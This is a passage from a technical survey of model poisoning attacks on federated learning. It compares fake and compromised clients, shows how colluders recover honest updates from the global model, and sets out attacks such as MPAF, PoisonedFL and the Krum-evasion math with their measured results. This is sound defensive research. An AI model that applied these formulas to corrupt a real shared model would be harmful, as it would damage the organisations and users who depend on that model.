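All of these results depend on the attacker having very few clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already keep out Sybil attackers, who enrol large numbers of fake clients. They say that if someone could run millions of fake accounts, the provider should improve its device checks before using federated learning. They cite a 2019 CNN report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. Fake identities do exist on that scale, but opening a social media account is easier than getting a fake device past a security check.

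Cao and Gong published MPAF in 2022 partly as a reply. They accept that an attacker can't afford to compromise a large share of real phones, but argue that it can use imitation phones instead. Free programs called emulators let one computer imitate many Android phones. The attacker fully controls each imitation phone and has no malware scanner to evade.

Fake clients have no real data, so the attacker can't train honestly to learn what a normal update looks like. Cao and Gong assume that the attacker knows nothing except the global models it receives, not even the aggregation rule or how large a step the server takes each round. They first tried two simple attacks, in which the fake clients send either random noise or the reverse of the last change in the global model. Both worked against plain averaging but did little against the median and trimmed mean. Cao and Gong suspect that the fake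 updates point in different directions from round to round and partly cancel. A hundred equal-sized updates in random directions typically move a model only about as far as ten in the same direction.

MPAF avoids this by choosing one bad model at the start and pulling the global model towards it in every round. Cao and Gong tested it with 1,000 real clients. Ten fake clients were enough to reduce plain averaging to random guessing. With 100 fakes, accuracy on Purchase fell by 32% under the trimmed mean, compared with at most 4% for the simpler attacks, and with 250 fakes it fell by 49%, even though the server knew how many fakes there were and trimmed accordingly. These results changed little when the server selected only 1% of clients per round.

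Cao and Gong also combined the trimmed mean with a limit on update length on Fashion-MNIST. The model reached 85% accuracy without an attack or a limit, and 68% under attack with the best limit they found. A stricter limit blocked more of the attack but shortened honest updates so much that the model learned poorly.

These experiments don't contradict Shejwalkar and colleagues' results for robust rules, because the large losses under those rules came with far more attackers. In a service with a million real phones, 100 fakes per 1,000 clients would mean 100,000 fakes. Emulators make each one cheap to create, but Cao and Gong simulated the training and did not test whether a live service would accept that many. The disagreement is therefore about whether a service can stop fake clients from enrolling. It has to expect many if it accepts any copy of its app, but it may be able to keep most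 of them out if it checks devices reliably.

### What fake and compromised clients cost

*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares the two kinds of attacker and adds one who uses both. One set of experiments uses FEMNIST and starts with 3,400 real clients. The server limits the length of updates, and accuracy without an attack is 87.49%.

| Attacker's clients | Share of all clients | Cost | Accuracy lost, in points |
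|---|---|---|---|
| 179 fake | 5% | $179 | 1.44 |
| 4 compromised and 175 fake | 5% | $400 | 1.84 |
| 170 compromised | 5% | $17,000 | 3.03 |
| 378 fake | 10% | $378 | 3.72 |
| 4 compromised and 374 fake | 10% | $400 | 4.09 |

For the same number of clients, compromised ones do about twice as much damage as fake ones but cost almost a hundred times as much. An attacker can do more damage with twice as many fake clients, for $378, than with 170 compromised clients, for $17,000. Compromised clients make more sense if the server's checks, rather than money, limit how many clients the attacker can enrol.

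#### Where the prices come from

*Fake or Compromised?* bases its prices on an assumed application that trains on images from internet-connected devices such as traffic cameras, and an assumed attacker who buys access to hijacked devices for $1 each. Only 1% of these devices run the application and hold real data for it, and the seller doesn't know which ones. The attacker therefore has to buy 100 devices to get one compromised client, which costs $100. Any hijacked device can serve as a fake client once the attacker installs the application, so a fake client costs $1.

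The hundredfold difference in price therefore follows from the 1% assumption. If one device in ten ran the application, 170 compromised clients would cost $1,700. A fake client could also cost less, since an emulator doesn't require a hijacked device. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a new phone costs $25, well below $100, but a new phone lacks the real user data that an attacker gets for the higher price.

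The mixed attacker buys 400 devices to find 4 clients with real data, then uses 175 of the others, which would otherwise go unused, as fakes. At these prices, it can increase the number of fakes to 374 without spending more, so both mixed attacks in the table cost $400.

#### How the mixed attacker uses real data

The mixed attacker trains a diffusion model on the images from its few compromised clients, uses it to generate similar images, and distributes these among its fake clients. In each round, it picks 25 fake clients and trains on their images as an honest client would, which gives it a rough estimate of honest updates. It then works out the largest harmful change that the server's rule is likely to accept, and all its selected clients send that change.

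Very little real data can be enough. These are the losses on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, when the attacker controls 10% of the clients and the system starts with 1,000 real ones:

| Server's method | 112 fake ($112) | 1 compromised, 110 fake ($111) | 5 compromised, 106 fake ($500) | 100 compromised ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 27.01 | 42.52 | 42.57 | 42.95 |
| Trimmed mean | 39.78 | 54.24 | 55.77 | 55.83 |
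| Multi-Krum | 1.32 | 35.20 | 47.79 | 49.29 |
| Strict length limit | 26.34 | 29.40 | 34.07 | 37.13 |

Multi-Krum almost completely stops fake clients that have no real data, because their updates look nothing like honest ones. It no longer does so once the attacker has one compromised client, even though in this experiment that client held only one picture of an aeroplane and none from three of the ten classes. With five compromised clients, the attack does nearly as much damage as with 100.

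Most of this effect comes from the generated images. When the attacker copied the five clients' real images to its fakes, the loss under Multi-Krum was 6.52 points instead of 47.79. *Fake or Compromised?* attributes the smaller loss to the copied data producing nearly identical updates, which give the attacker a poor idea of how far it can deviate.

#### When a length limit stops working

Shejwalkar and colleagues favour a limit on update length, but on CIFAR-10 this defence fails against plain fakes. *Fake or Compromised?* explains that as the model improves, honest clients have less left to change and send shorter updates, while the fakes keep sending updates of the maximum length. In one test of 2,000 rounds, the fakes' updates were longer than the honest ones after round 1,500 and so had more effect. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and honest updates have shrunk to 0.05. Each fake then has as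 much effect as ten honest clients, so fakes that make up 10% of clients can outweigh all the honest ones.

The server can set a stricter limit, but this lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks. With a limit of 2.0, the model reached 83.68% accuracy without an attack, and 53 fakes costing $53 reduced that by 44 points. With a limit of 0.5, accuracy without an attack was almost five points lower, at 78.86%, but the same fakes reduced it by only 8 points. The results also vary greatly between datasets. On FEMNIST, the same share of fakes reduced accuracy by less than two points under either limit.

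Like Shejwalkar and colleagues, *Fake or Compromised?* measures the highest accuracy reached in any round, so the final models may have been less accurate than these figures suggest. Its attackers also make up at least 5% of clients. The results support using simple defences when attackers are rare, but also show that those defences work only if the service keeps fake clients rare.

### A federation of ten hospitals

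Fake clients are less of a concern when ten hospitals train a model together, because the members know each other. But a single dishonest hospital is 10% of the federation, a percentage that would seem extreme among phones. Even among 100 organisations, one attacker is 1%, which is ten times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning and a hundred times their limit for model poisoning, so applying limits that low to organisations amounts to assuming that there are no attackers.

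Shejwalkar and colleagues make that assumption about model poisoning in federated learning between organisations. They point to contracts and well-maintained software, and say that an outsider would need access to a bank's or hospital's systems for much of the training, whereas ordinary data breaches are brief and only steal information. They also say that an attack by members would require several to collude or one to hack, but a hospital can change its own update without doing either.

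Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore tested only attacks by the people who supply an organisation's data, such as patients or bank customers. They simulated 50 organisations and either spread the malicious users evenly among them or concentrated them in a few. Neither version had any effect, even with plain averaging, because honest users or honest organisations outweighed the bad data. This is reassuring about patients who supply false records, but the experiments didn't cover a hospital that writes its own update. Under plain averaging, one such hospital could move the global model almost anywhere it liked. Whether to plan for that depends on how far the members trust each other's contracts and staff, not on the price of hijacked phones.

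## How much attackers lose by not seeing honest clients' models

Attackers can see honest clients' updates in only the first of the four positions. In the other three, how much they lose depends on what they can work out from the global model and from training honestly on their own data.

### What the global model gives away

If the server weights all clients' updates equally when averaging them, colluders can recover the honest clients' average update one round late. They multiply the change in the global model by $n$, subtract their own updates and divide by $n - m$, as the section on the second position explained.

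If two of three clients collude, they can calculate the third client's exact update. Suppose the colluders sent +0.2 and −0.1 for some parameter and the global value rose by 0.15. That change is the average of the three updates, so they add up to 0.45 and the honest client sent +0.35. Encrypting the uploads doesn't prevent this, because the colluders use only the global change and their own updates.

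The encrypted system by Cai and colleagues needs at least two honest clients because the average of a single client would reveal what that client sent. If two honest clients have an average of 0.1, both may have sent 0.1, or one may have sent +0.4 and the other −0.2. Hiding the individual values protects privacy but does little against poisoning, because an attacker who wants to push against the honest clients needs their combined direction, and the average reveals it.

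Servers often weight clients by how much data they hold, and clients may not know how many others took part. Under plain averaging, colluders can get around both problems. Let $p$ be their combined weight, $\bar{a}$ the weighted average of their own updates, and $\Delta$ the change in the global model. The honest clients' weighted average is then

$$\bar{u}_{\text{honest}} = \frac{\Delta - p\,\bar{a}}{1 - p}$$

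To find their combined weight $p$, the colluders can all send the same value for a parameter that honest clients barely change. If they send +5 and the global value rises by 1.0, $p$ is about 0.2. They can measure $p$ and recover the average in the same round, so this works even if the participants change from round to round.

The recovery fails worse when the server uses a robust aggregation rule. In the toy round from the first section, five clients sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 40, and the median was 1.1. An attacker who applied the averaging formula to the median would get (5 × 1.1 − 40) / 4, or about −8.6. The honest clients' average was about 1.08, so the median is a much better estimate. Attackers who know the server uses the median can skip the subtraction, but those who don't know the rule can't tell which estimate to trust.

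Noise also makes the recovery less accurate. If the server adds noise with standard deviation $s$ to the average, the recovered honest average has an error with standard deviation $ns/(n-m)$. That is 1.25$s$ with two colluders among ten clients, and 3$s$ with two among three. If the clients add the noise instead, the colluders recover the average of the honest clients' noisy uploads. They learn less about anyone's data from this average, but it still helps them with poisoning because the server combines those same noisy uploads.

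### Estimating honest updates from the colluders' own

Attackers who want to blend in need to know how far apart the honest updates are, which an average doesn't show. In *A Little Is Enough*, colluders estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each parameter from their own honest updates, and all send $\mu + z\sigma$.

The preprint, from February 2019, chooses the largest $z$ that should still let the attackers control the median. For that, their value and the values beyond it must together make up a majority. The $m$ attackers therefore need

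$$s = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - m$$

honest clients whose values lie even further out than theirs. The preprint sets $z$ to the largest value for which

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n - s}{n}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations above the mean. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, $s$ is 2, the right-hand side is 0.96, and $z$ is 1.75.

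This formula divides by all 50 clients, although the two outliers must come from the 26 honest ones. Using $(n - m - s)/(n - m)$ instead gives 24/26, or about 0.92, and lowers $z$ to about 1.43. Among 26 independent normal values, the chance that at least two exceed 1.75 standard deviations is only about 28%, but it is about 60% for 1.43. When fewer than two do, the attackers still pull the median up towards the highest honest values, but their values stand out more than they intended.

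The attack also depends on how well the colluders estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$. If all clients have similar data, the mean of 12 colluders' updates typically misses the true mean by about 0.29 standard deviations, and their estimate of the standard deviation is off by about a fifth. In the preprint's MNIST test, the 12 attackers among 51 clients shifted their values by 1.5 standard deviations to leave room for such errors.

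In the CIFAR-10 experiment, about 20% of clients were attackers, and they shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The attack reduced this by 28% under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean and 66% under Krum. These must be relative reductions, since 66 percentage points is more than the original accuracy. Small, well-chosen shifts can therefore do serious harm, and colluders can find them using only their own data. But the preprint doesn't compare this attack with one that uses the honest clients' true mean and standard deviation, so its results don't show how much the attackers lost by estimating them.

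### The same attacks with and without honest models

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* comes closest to varying only what attackers can see. It simulates 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, with moderately non-IID data. All clients take part in every round, and the attacker knows the aggregation rule whether or not it can see honest clients' models. Each result is an average of 50 runs.

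The attacker tries to push every parameter opposite to the direction it would move without an attack. Against the trimmed mean and the median, an attacker with full knowledge sends values just beyond the highest or lowest honest one. An attacker with partial knowledge guesses the direction from its own clients' honestly trained models and sends values three to four standard deviations from their mean. Against Krum, the attacker looks for the model furthest in the harmful direction that Krum would still select, using its own clients' models as stand-ins if it can't see the honest ones.

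Each cell in the table gives the model's error rate, in per cent, with no attack, when attackers have partial knowledge, and when they have full knowledge. Logistic regression is a simpler model than a neural network, and CH-MNIST contains tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer.

| Data and model | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 14 / 72 / 80 | 12 / 23 / 52 | 13 / 19 / 29 |
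| MNIST, neural network | 11 / 75 / 77 | 6 / 14 / 23 | 6 / 28 / 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | 16 / 90 / 91 | 10 / 26 / 28 | 9 / 21 / 29 |
| CH-MNIST, neural network | 29 / 73 / 81 | 17 / 69 / 69 | 17 / 57 / 63 |
| Breast cancer records, neural network | 3 / 17 / 17 | 2 / 14 / 15 | 3 / 17 / 18 |

In 11 of the 15 comparisons, attackers who saw only their own models did more than 80% of the damage that attackers with full knowledge did. The largest gap was for logistic regression with the trimmed mean, where attackers with partial knowledge raised the error by 11 points and those with full knowledge raised it by 40.

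Under the trimmed mean, attackers with partial knowledge lose mainly by guessing directions wrong. How far they go beyond the honest values hardly matters, because the server drops the extremes either way. For the neural network on MNIST, they guessed the direction correctly for 76% of parameters. If all parameters mattered equally, the wrong guesses would cancel some of the right ones and leave 76 − 24 = 52% of the full push. The attack actually raised error by 8 points, or 47% of the 17 points achieved with full knowledge. The two percentages may be close partly by luck, since error doesn't have to rise in proportion to the push. With 50 clients, ten of them compromised, the share of correct guesses fell to 72%.

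The gap also depends on which model the server keeps. In the table, the server keeps the final model, but in another test it kept the model with the lowest error from any round. For the neural network on MNIST with the median, the final models had errors of 28% with partial knowledge and 32% with full knowledge. Keeping the lowest-error model reduced the partial-knowledge error to 11% but left the full-knowledge error at 32%. The attackers with partial knowledge had probably left the model fairly accurate in at least one round. A real server would find it harder to identify the best model, because the experiment used the test data to choose it.

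Knowing the server's aggregation rule can matter more than seeing honest clients' models. For logistic regression on MNIST with Krum, attackers who couldn't see honest models did 8 percentage points less damage than those who could, but an attack designed for the trimmed mean did no damage to Krum. An attack designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error from 12% to 15%, while one designed for the trimmed mean raised it to 25%.

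The attack on Krum searches only for updates along one line from the current global model, and a broader search might find more damaging ones. Seeing honest clients' models could therefore help attackers more than the table shows.

### Attackers with no real data

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, compared an attacker who saw every honest update with one who had even less information than those above. They simulated 1,200 real clients and 240 fake ones, with the server selecting 10% of clients per round. The second attacker had no real data, so it used the global models from the first 40 rounds to reconstruct images resembling the clients' data, then trained the fake clients on them. The reconstructions were quite good, since a model trained only on reconstructed digits misclassified 9.94% of real MNIST test images.

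The experiments used the Fang attack and the Min-Max attack from *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021). The table gives percentage error rates with no attack, with reconstructed data, and with every honest update visible to the attackers.

| Rule and attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Median, Fang | 4.7 / 4.7 / 8.4 | 20.6 / 23.3 / 27.8 |
| Median, Min-Max | 4.7 / 4.8 / 8.5 | 20.6 / 22.1 / 23.3 |
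| Trimmed mean, Fang | 2.1 / 5.5 / 5.7 | 15.4 / 25.5 / 28.0 |
| Trimmed mean, Min-Max | 2.1 / 5.4 / 5.7 | 15.4 / 19.8 / 23.7 |
| FLTrust, Min-Max | 3.4 / 3.7 / 12.6 | 16.7 / 16.5 / 21.3 |

Attacks caused a higher error rate when the attacker saw honest updates in 14 of the 16 comparisons that Xie, Fang and Gong made. They did damage only with that knowledge against the median on MNIST and against FLTrust on both datasets. The knowledge barely helped against the trimmed mean on MNIST. The table leaves out the Fang attack on FLTrust because its full-knowledge figures are identical to those for another defence and don't match the paper's main results.

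Colluders with partial knowledge should do better than these fake clients, because they have real data and can train on it honestly. They therefore probably lose less than the gaps shown in the table.

### Three levels of knowledge with noisy uploads

*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* tests attackers at its three levels of knowledge, from those who don't know how many clients there are to those who intercept honest clients' uploads. Most tests use 20 clients with nearly identical data.

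Knowing the number of clients seems to help two attackers a great deal under plain averaging. In one set of tests of LDPSGD, a protocol in which clients add noise to their gradients during training, the error on Fashion-MNIST was 22% without an attack. It was 56% when the attackers reversed their training loss, and 90% when they used the number of clients to calculate what to send to replace the global model with a harmful one.

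But the second attack also enlarges the harmful change tenfold, because two attackers have to outweigh 20 clients. Attackers who didn't know the number of clients could multiply by a high guess, and plain averaging wouldn't stop them from overshooting. Most of the extra damage probably came from the size of the updates, not from knowing the exact number of clients.

The same study's results for robust rules fit this explanation. On the same task with three attackers, the error under the trimmed mean was 32% when the attackers didn't know the number of clients and 39% when they did. Under Multi-Krum, knowing the number lowered the error from 31% to 22%, the same as with no attack, probably because Multi-Krum rejected the enlarged updates.

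Attackers at the highest level use the intercepted uploads to keep their own updates within a range that the server will probably accept. Three attackers using this method against the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST pushed the error above 50%. However, under PrivateFL, a related protocol in which each client also keeps a private input layer, three attackers reached a similar error of 55% without seeing any honest uploads, by leaving out the noise that the protocol requires.

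These tests don't isolate the effect of knowledge, because each level of knowledge is tested with a different attack, and the most informed attackers also tailor theirs to the aggregation rule. The informed attack also wasn't always the most damaging. In one CIFAR-10 test with Multi-Krum, it left the model with 17.3% accuracy, while random uploads left it with 12.7%.

### PoisonedFL pushes the same way every round

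PoisonedFL, the most damaging attack in most of Xie, Fang and Gong's tests, uses no information about individual honest clients. Before the attack begins, the attacker randomly assigns each parameter a direction, up or down. The fake clients then push each parameter that way in every round. A model that moves far enough in a random direction stops working, so the attacker doesn't need to know which way honest training would take it.

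The attacker does need updates that look normal in size. For this, it uses the last change in the global model, $g$, and the update that its own clients sent in that round, $a$. It scales $a$ to the length of $g$, subtracts it, and keeps the relative sizes of the entries without their signs:

$$v = \frac{\left|\, g - \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\lVert a \rVert}\, a \,\right|}{\left\lVert\, g - \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\lVert a \rVert}\, a \,\right\rVert}$$

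This is a rough version of recovering the honest average that doesn't require knowing the number of clients or their weights. Suppose a model has two parameters, which changed by 0.3 and 0.4, and two attackers among ten clients each sent (3, −4). The scaled update is (0.3, −0.4), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8), so the relative sizes are 0 and 1. The exact formula gives an honest average of (−0.375, 1.5), with relative sizes of about 0.24 and 0.97, so the rough version is close for the larger entry but misses the smaller one.

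The attacker scales its whole update to a multiple of the length of the global model's last change, starting at eight times that length. It then checks whether the global model has moved in the chosen direction over the past 50 rounds more than chance would explain. If not, it assumes that the server is rejecting its updates and reduces the multiple by 30%, but never below 0.5.

The next table shows percentage error rates on CIFAR-10. The third column gives the highest error rate among five attacks with access to every honest client's update. MPAF, like PoisonedFL, has access only to the global model. Random guessing gives an error rate of 90%.

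| Server's method | No attack | Best attack that sees honest updates | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 34.75 | 45.02 | 34.77 | 90.00 |
| Median | 34.47 | 54.55 | 61.04 | 90.01 |
| Trimmed mean | 34.68 | 53.45 | 67.73 | 90.00 |
| Length limit | 34.99 | 62.90 | 90.02 | 90.02 |
| FLTrust | 34.83 | 46.51 | 34.03 | 88.81 |
| FLAME | 37.52 | 43.26 | 37.00 | 80.12 |

PoisonedFL produced a higher error than every rival attack in 32 of the 40 combinations of five datasets and eight defences. The Fang attack, which sees honest clients' models, clearly beat it on the shopping records with the trimmed mean, producing an error of 70.02% compared with 53.86% for PoisonedFL.

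Xie, Fang and Gong explain these results by how often attackers change direction. They tracked the Fang attack on MNIST with the trimmed mean. In roughly the first 1,000 rounds, the attack reversed direction on about 10% of parameters from one round to the next, and the model's error was high. In about the last 1,500 rounds, it reversed direction on more than 40%, and the model recovered.

Reversals weaken an attack because they cancel earlier progress. A parameter that moves one step in the same direction in each of 1,500 rounds ends up 1,500 steps from where it started. If its direction instead has a 40% chance of reversing each round, it typically ends up only about 47 steps away. The Fang attackers used honest updates to find the most harmful direction for each round, but that direction sometimes reversed, so their pushes partly cancelled over time.

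#### Whether PoisonedFL would benefit from seeing honest updates

Seeing honest updates could still help attackers, even though PoisonedFL succeeds without them. An attacker who saw them could run PoisonedFL with the real sizes of normal updates instead of its estimate. Xie, Fang and Gong didn't test this, but they did test the attack without the estimate, with fake clients changing every parameter by the same amount. It did much less damage against Multi-Krum and FLTrust and about the same against several other defences.

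In another test, the attackers used a huge fixed multiple instead of the adjustable one. PoisonedFL still worked against the median, the trimmed mean and the length limit, but not against Multi-Krum, which can reject whole updates. Information about honest updates therefore matters most against defences that judge each update as a whole.

Multi-Krum accepted only about 32% of PoisonedFL's updates on the shopping records, and FLAME accepted about 44%, according to the supplement to the paper's 2025 conference version. An attacker with better information might have got more of them accepted.

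PoisonedFL also requires regular access to the global model. With 240 fake clients and 10% of clients selected per round, about 24 fake clients take part in each round, so the attacker receives every version of the model. A few phones working alone would receive far fewer versions, which is also a problem for XFED.

### What remains of the advantage

Seeing honest updates usually makes a given attack stronger, but often not by much. In 12 of the 15 comparisons from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, full knowledge added at most eight points of error. The choice of attack can matter more. On CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean, PoisonedFL caused nearly 37 points more error than the best of the informed attacks, despite using less information.

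A tester who gives attackers every honest update, but runs only attacks that start over each round, could conclude that a defence works when PoisonedFL would break it. Letting attackers act consistently over thousands of rounds would make the test stricter than letting them see honest updates. It would also be more realistic, because any client that regularly receives the global model can attack this way.

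Seeing individual honest updates is more useful to attackers when the average isn't a good substitute. The Mimic attack copies one client, so it needs that client's update. An attacker who wants to learn about one hospital's patients also gains much more from that hospital's update than from the average of eight hospitals. Hiding individual updates therefore protects privacy more than it protects against poisoning.

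### When clients' data differ

Differences between clients' data help colluders hide, but they also make the colluders' own data a poorer guide to what honest clients will send.

Two sets of tests on MNIST with logistic regression suggest that colluders can do much less damage when what they see is a poorer guide to honest clients' models. In one set, the researchers gave each of the 100 clients a random share of 6,000 images. Attackers with partial knowledge did 75% of the damage that attackers with full knowledge did, under both the trimmed mean and the median. In the main tests, which used the full dataset and distributed it unevenly, they did 28% under the trimmed mean and 38% under the median. The amount of data also changed, so uneven data may not explain the whole difference.

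Even in the tests with unevenly distributed data, the colluders together held fairly varied data. The clients formed ten groups, and each image had a 50% chance of going to the group for its digit. Twenty colluders picked at random would cover about nine of the ten groups, while two would cover at most two. Attackers could therefore lose more from partial knowledge when they control only a few clients with unusual data.

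The aggregation rule also matters. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* varied how evenly it split MNIST among 20 clients. Under Multi-Krum, attacks generally became more effective as the split became more uneven, and two attackers could stop the model from learning. Under the trimmed mean, three attackers reduced accuracy by only about 10% when the split was very uneven. The study suggests that the attackers' own unbalanced data made their updates uneven, so the server dropped more of their values.

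PoisonedFL avoids this problem because its fake clients don't use any data. On CIFAR-10, it kept the global model's accuracy close to random guessing, both when honest clients had similar data and when only some of them had examples of each class.

For colluders who rely on their own data, the loss depends on how typical that data is. Suppose two children's hospitals collude in a federation whose other members mostly treat adults. They could infer little about the other hospitals' updates from their own training, so they would gain a lot from seeing those updates. But if the server used plain averaging, they could still recover the average of the other hospitals' updates one round late, however different their patients were.

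## How many attackers collusion needs

Collusion takes at least two attackers by definition, but the number needed to change the model depends mainly on how the server combines updates. One attacker can control a plain average. Some other rules withstand one attacker but fail against two, while the median becomes gradually less robust as the number of attackers grows.

### One attacker controls an average

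The first section gave an example in which one client set a weighted average to a value of its choice. Blanchard and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that this always works. Suppose the server computes $F = \sum_i \lambda_i V_i$, where $V_i$ is client $i$'s update and the weights $\lambda_i$ are fixed and not zero. If client $n$ is the attacker and wants the result to be $U$, it sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\right)$$

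The server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$, which leaves $U$ minus all the honest terms, then adds the honest terms and gets exactly $U$. The server could prevent this by setting $\lambda_n$ to zero, but it would first have to know which client is the attacker.

The proof assumes the attacker sees the other updates, but a guess works nearly as well. If the weights add to one and the attacker's guess of the honest clients' average is off by $e$, the result differs from $U$ by $(1 - \lambda_n)e$, which is smaller than the error in the guess.

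When the server averages updates, one attacker can achieve anything that several can, but several can make each update less conspicuous. To move the average of 100 clients by 1, a lone attacker has to send a value about 100 above the honest ones, while ten attackers can each send a value about 10 above them. The smaller size matters once the server limits the length of updates.

### A rule that two attackers can beat and one can't

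Blanchard and colleagues also consider a server that picks the single update closest to all the others, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to them. For any value $u$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u - V_i)^2 = n\,(u - \bar V)^2 + \text{a constant}$$

where $\bar V$ is the mean of all the updates. The server therefore picks whichever update is nearest the mean.

Suppose three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, a lone attacker sends $x$, and the server picks the value closest to the mean, which is $(3 + x)/4$. The attacker's value is $\tfrac{3}{4}|x - 1|$ from the mean, while the value 1.0 is only $\tfrac{1}{4}|x - 1|$ from it. The server therefore never picks the attacker's value unless it is exactly 1.0. The attacker can only influence which honest update the server picks. For example, if it sends −97, the mean falls to −23.5 and the server picks 0.9.

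A partner can exploit this by sending −23.5. Adding a value equal to the mean leaves the mean unchanged, so the partner is at distance zero from it and the server picks −23.5. To make the server pick any other target $t$, the helper sends $4t - 3$, where 3 is the sum of the honest values, and the partner sends $t$.

They need to know very little about the honest clients. Suppose they guess that the honest mean is $1 + e$ instead of 1, and the helper still sends −97. The partner then sends

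$$\frac{3(1 + e) - 97}{4} = -23.5 + 0.75e$$

This also moves the mean of all five updates by $0.15e$, so the partner is only $0.6e$ away from it. For example, if the attackers guess that the honest mean is 0, the partner sends −24.25 and the mean of all five updates is −23.65. The partner is 0.6 away from that mean, and the nearest honest client is more than 24 away. With $n$ clients, the factor 0.6 becomes $(n-2)/n$, the fraction of clients that are honest.

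The attackers could therefore agree on both numbers before training and never communicate again. However, the attack needs both attackers in the same round. If the partner takes part without the other attacker, the server ignores its update.

#### How Krum limits the pair

Krum scores each client using only its nearest neighbours, so a distant partner has no effect. With five clients, Krum can allow for at most one attacker, and each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The partner at −23.5 scores about 1,200 and the client at 1.0 scores 0.02, so Krum returns 1.0.

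The pair can still get their value selected by staying close to the honest values. If both attackers send 0.76, each has one neighbour at distance zero and another, the honest value 0.9, at distance 0.14. Each attacker's score is therefore 0.14², or 0.0196, which is just below 0.02, so Krum returns 0.76. If only one attacker sent 0.76 and Krum still counted two neighbours, that attacker would score about 0.077 and would not be selected. The attack therefore needs the second attacker here too, but it moves the result only slightly below the lowest honest value.

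### One attacker against robust rules

In models with many parameters, a lone attacker can do more than these one-parameter examples suggest. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) claims that one bad client can cause training with any robust rule known at the time to produce a useless model. It argues that distance can't distinguish an update that differs slightly on every parameter from one that differs enormously on a single parameter.

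To see how much room this leaves, suppose a model has $d$ parameters and honest updates vary around the true gradient with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each. Two honest updates are then about $2d\sigma^2$ apart in squared distance, because both of them vary. The true gradient itself is only about $d\sigma^2$ from each honest update. An attacker who knows the true gradient and adds a deviation of length $D$ is at squared distance $d\sigma^2 + D^2$. It is closer to the honest clients than they are to each other if

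$$D < \sigma\sqrt{d}$$

With a million parameters and $\sigma = 0.01$, the limit is 10. Krum would pick an update that matches the true gradient on every parameter but one, where it is off by almost 10, or nearly a thousand standard deviations. The attacker could instead shift every parameter by almost one standard deviation, much as *A Little Is Enough* does.

This calculation requires the attacker to know the true gradient better than an honest client does. If the attacker starts from one ordinary update of its own, it is already $2d\sigma^2$ away from the others and has no room to deviate. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that an attacker can avoid spying by estimating the gradient itself. It would have to use more data than an ordinary client does, and data that resembles everyone else's.

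#### What the experiments tested

None of El Mhamdi and colleagues' experiments had a single attacker. Most used the largest number that each rule allows. They compared Krum with GeoMed, which picks the update with the smallest total distance to the others, and Brute, which finds the most tightly clustered group of $n - f$ updates and averages it. (Brute is impractical for large systems. With 57 clients and 27 attackers, checking a billion groups per second would take more than five months for each round.)

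On MNIST, 27 of 57 clients attacked Krum and GeoMed for the first 50 rounds. Neither model had recovered 950 rounds later. On CIFAR-10, 18 of 39 clients attacked throughout, which reduced accuracy under Krum by 33% and prevented GeoMed from producing a useful model. Brute withstood five attackers among 11 clients in both tests, but it failed in supplementary tests with another version of the attack or a higher learning rate.

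Krum and GeoMed still failed on MNIST at a high learning rate when nine of the 39 clients were attackers. At one fifth of that rate, both defenses withstood the attack, but the model learned slowly.

These results don't show what one attacker could do, because colluders who send identical updates improve each other's scores. El Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that $f$ attackers at Krum's limit can deviate about $\sqrt{f}$ times as far as one, so 27 attackers could deviate about five times as far. The claim about a single attacker is therefore supported by the calculation, not by these results. Brute's results also suggest that "any rule" is too strong.

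### What a second honest update is worth

Attackers who can't see honest updates need at least two of their own to measure how much updates vary. The usual formula for estimating a standard deviation from $m$ values,

$$\hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i - \bar x)^2}$$

divides zero by zero when $m = 1$.

Two values are enough to estimate a standard deviation, but the estimate is poor. If the values come from a normal distribution, the estimate is less than half the true standard deviation about 38% of the time. With ten values, the typical error is about a quarter of the true value. Many of these errors average out over a whole model, so two updates with a million parameters each can give a quite accurate estimate of how far apart honest updates usually are, even though the estimate for any one parameter is poor.

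A second update also improves the attackers' estimate of the true gradient. The squared distance between the average of $m$ honest updates and any other honest update is about $d\sigma^2(1 + 1/m)$. This is $2d\sigma^2$ for one attacker, which leaves no room to deviate under Krum, and $1.5d\sigma^2$ for two, which leaves some. A lone attacker could get the same benefit by training on twice as much data as an ordinary client.

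Identical updates help as well. If $m$ attackers among $n$ clients shift every parameter by $z$ standard deviations, and the server allows for exactly $m$ attackers, each attacker has $m - 1$ partners at distance zero. Krum picks their update if

$$(n - 2m - 1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{m} + z^2\right) < 2\,(n - m - 2)$$

assuming that honest updates vary independently and that the model has many parameters.

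#### How the possible shift grows

The table applies the median formula from *A Little Is Enough* to 50 clients, first as published and then with the previous section's correction, which counts only honest clients. The last column uses the Krum inequality above. All shifts are in standard deviations.

| Attackers | Honest clients who must lie further out | Shift by the preprint's formula | Shift counting only honest clients | Largest shift that Krum would pick |
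|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | None | None |
| 2 | 24 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.74 |
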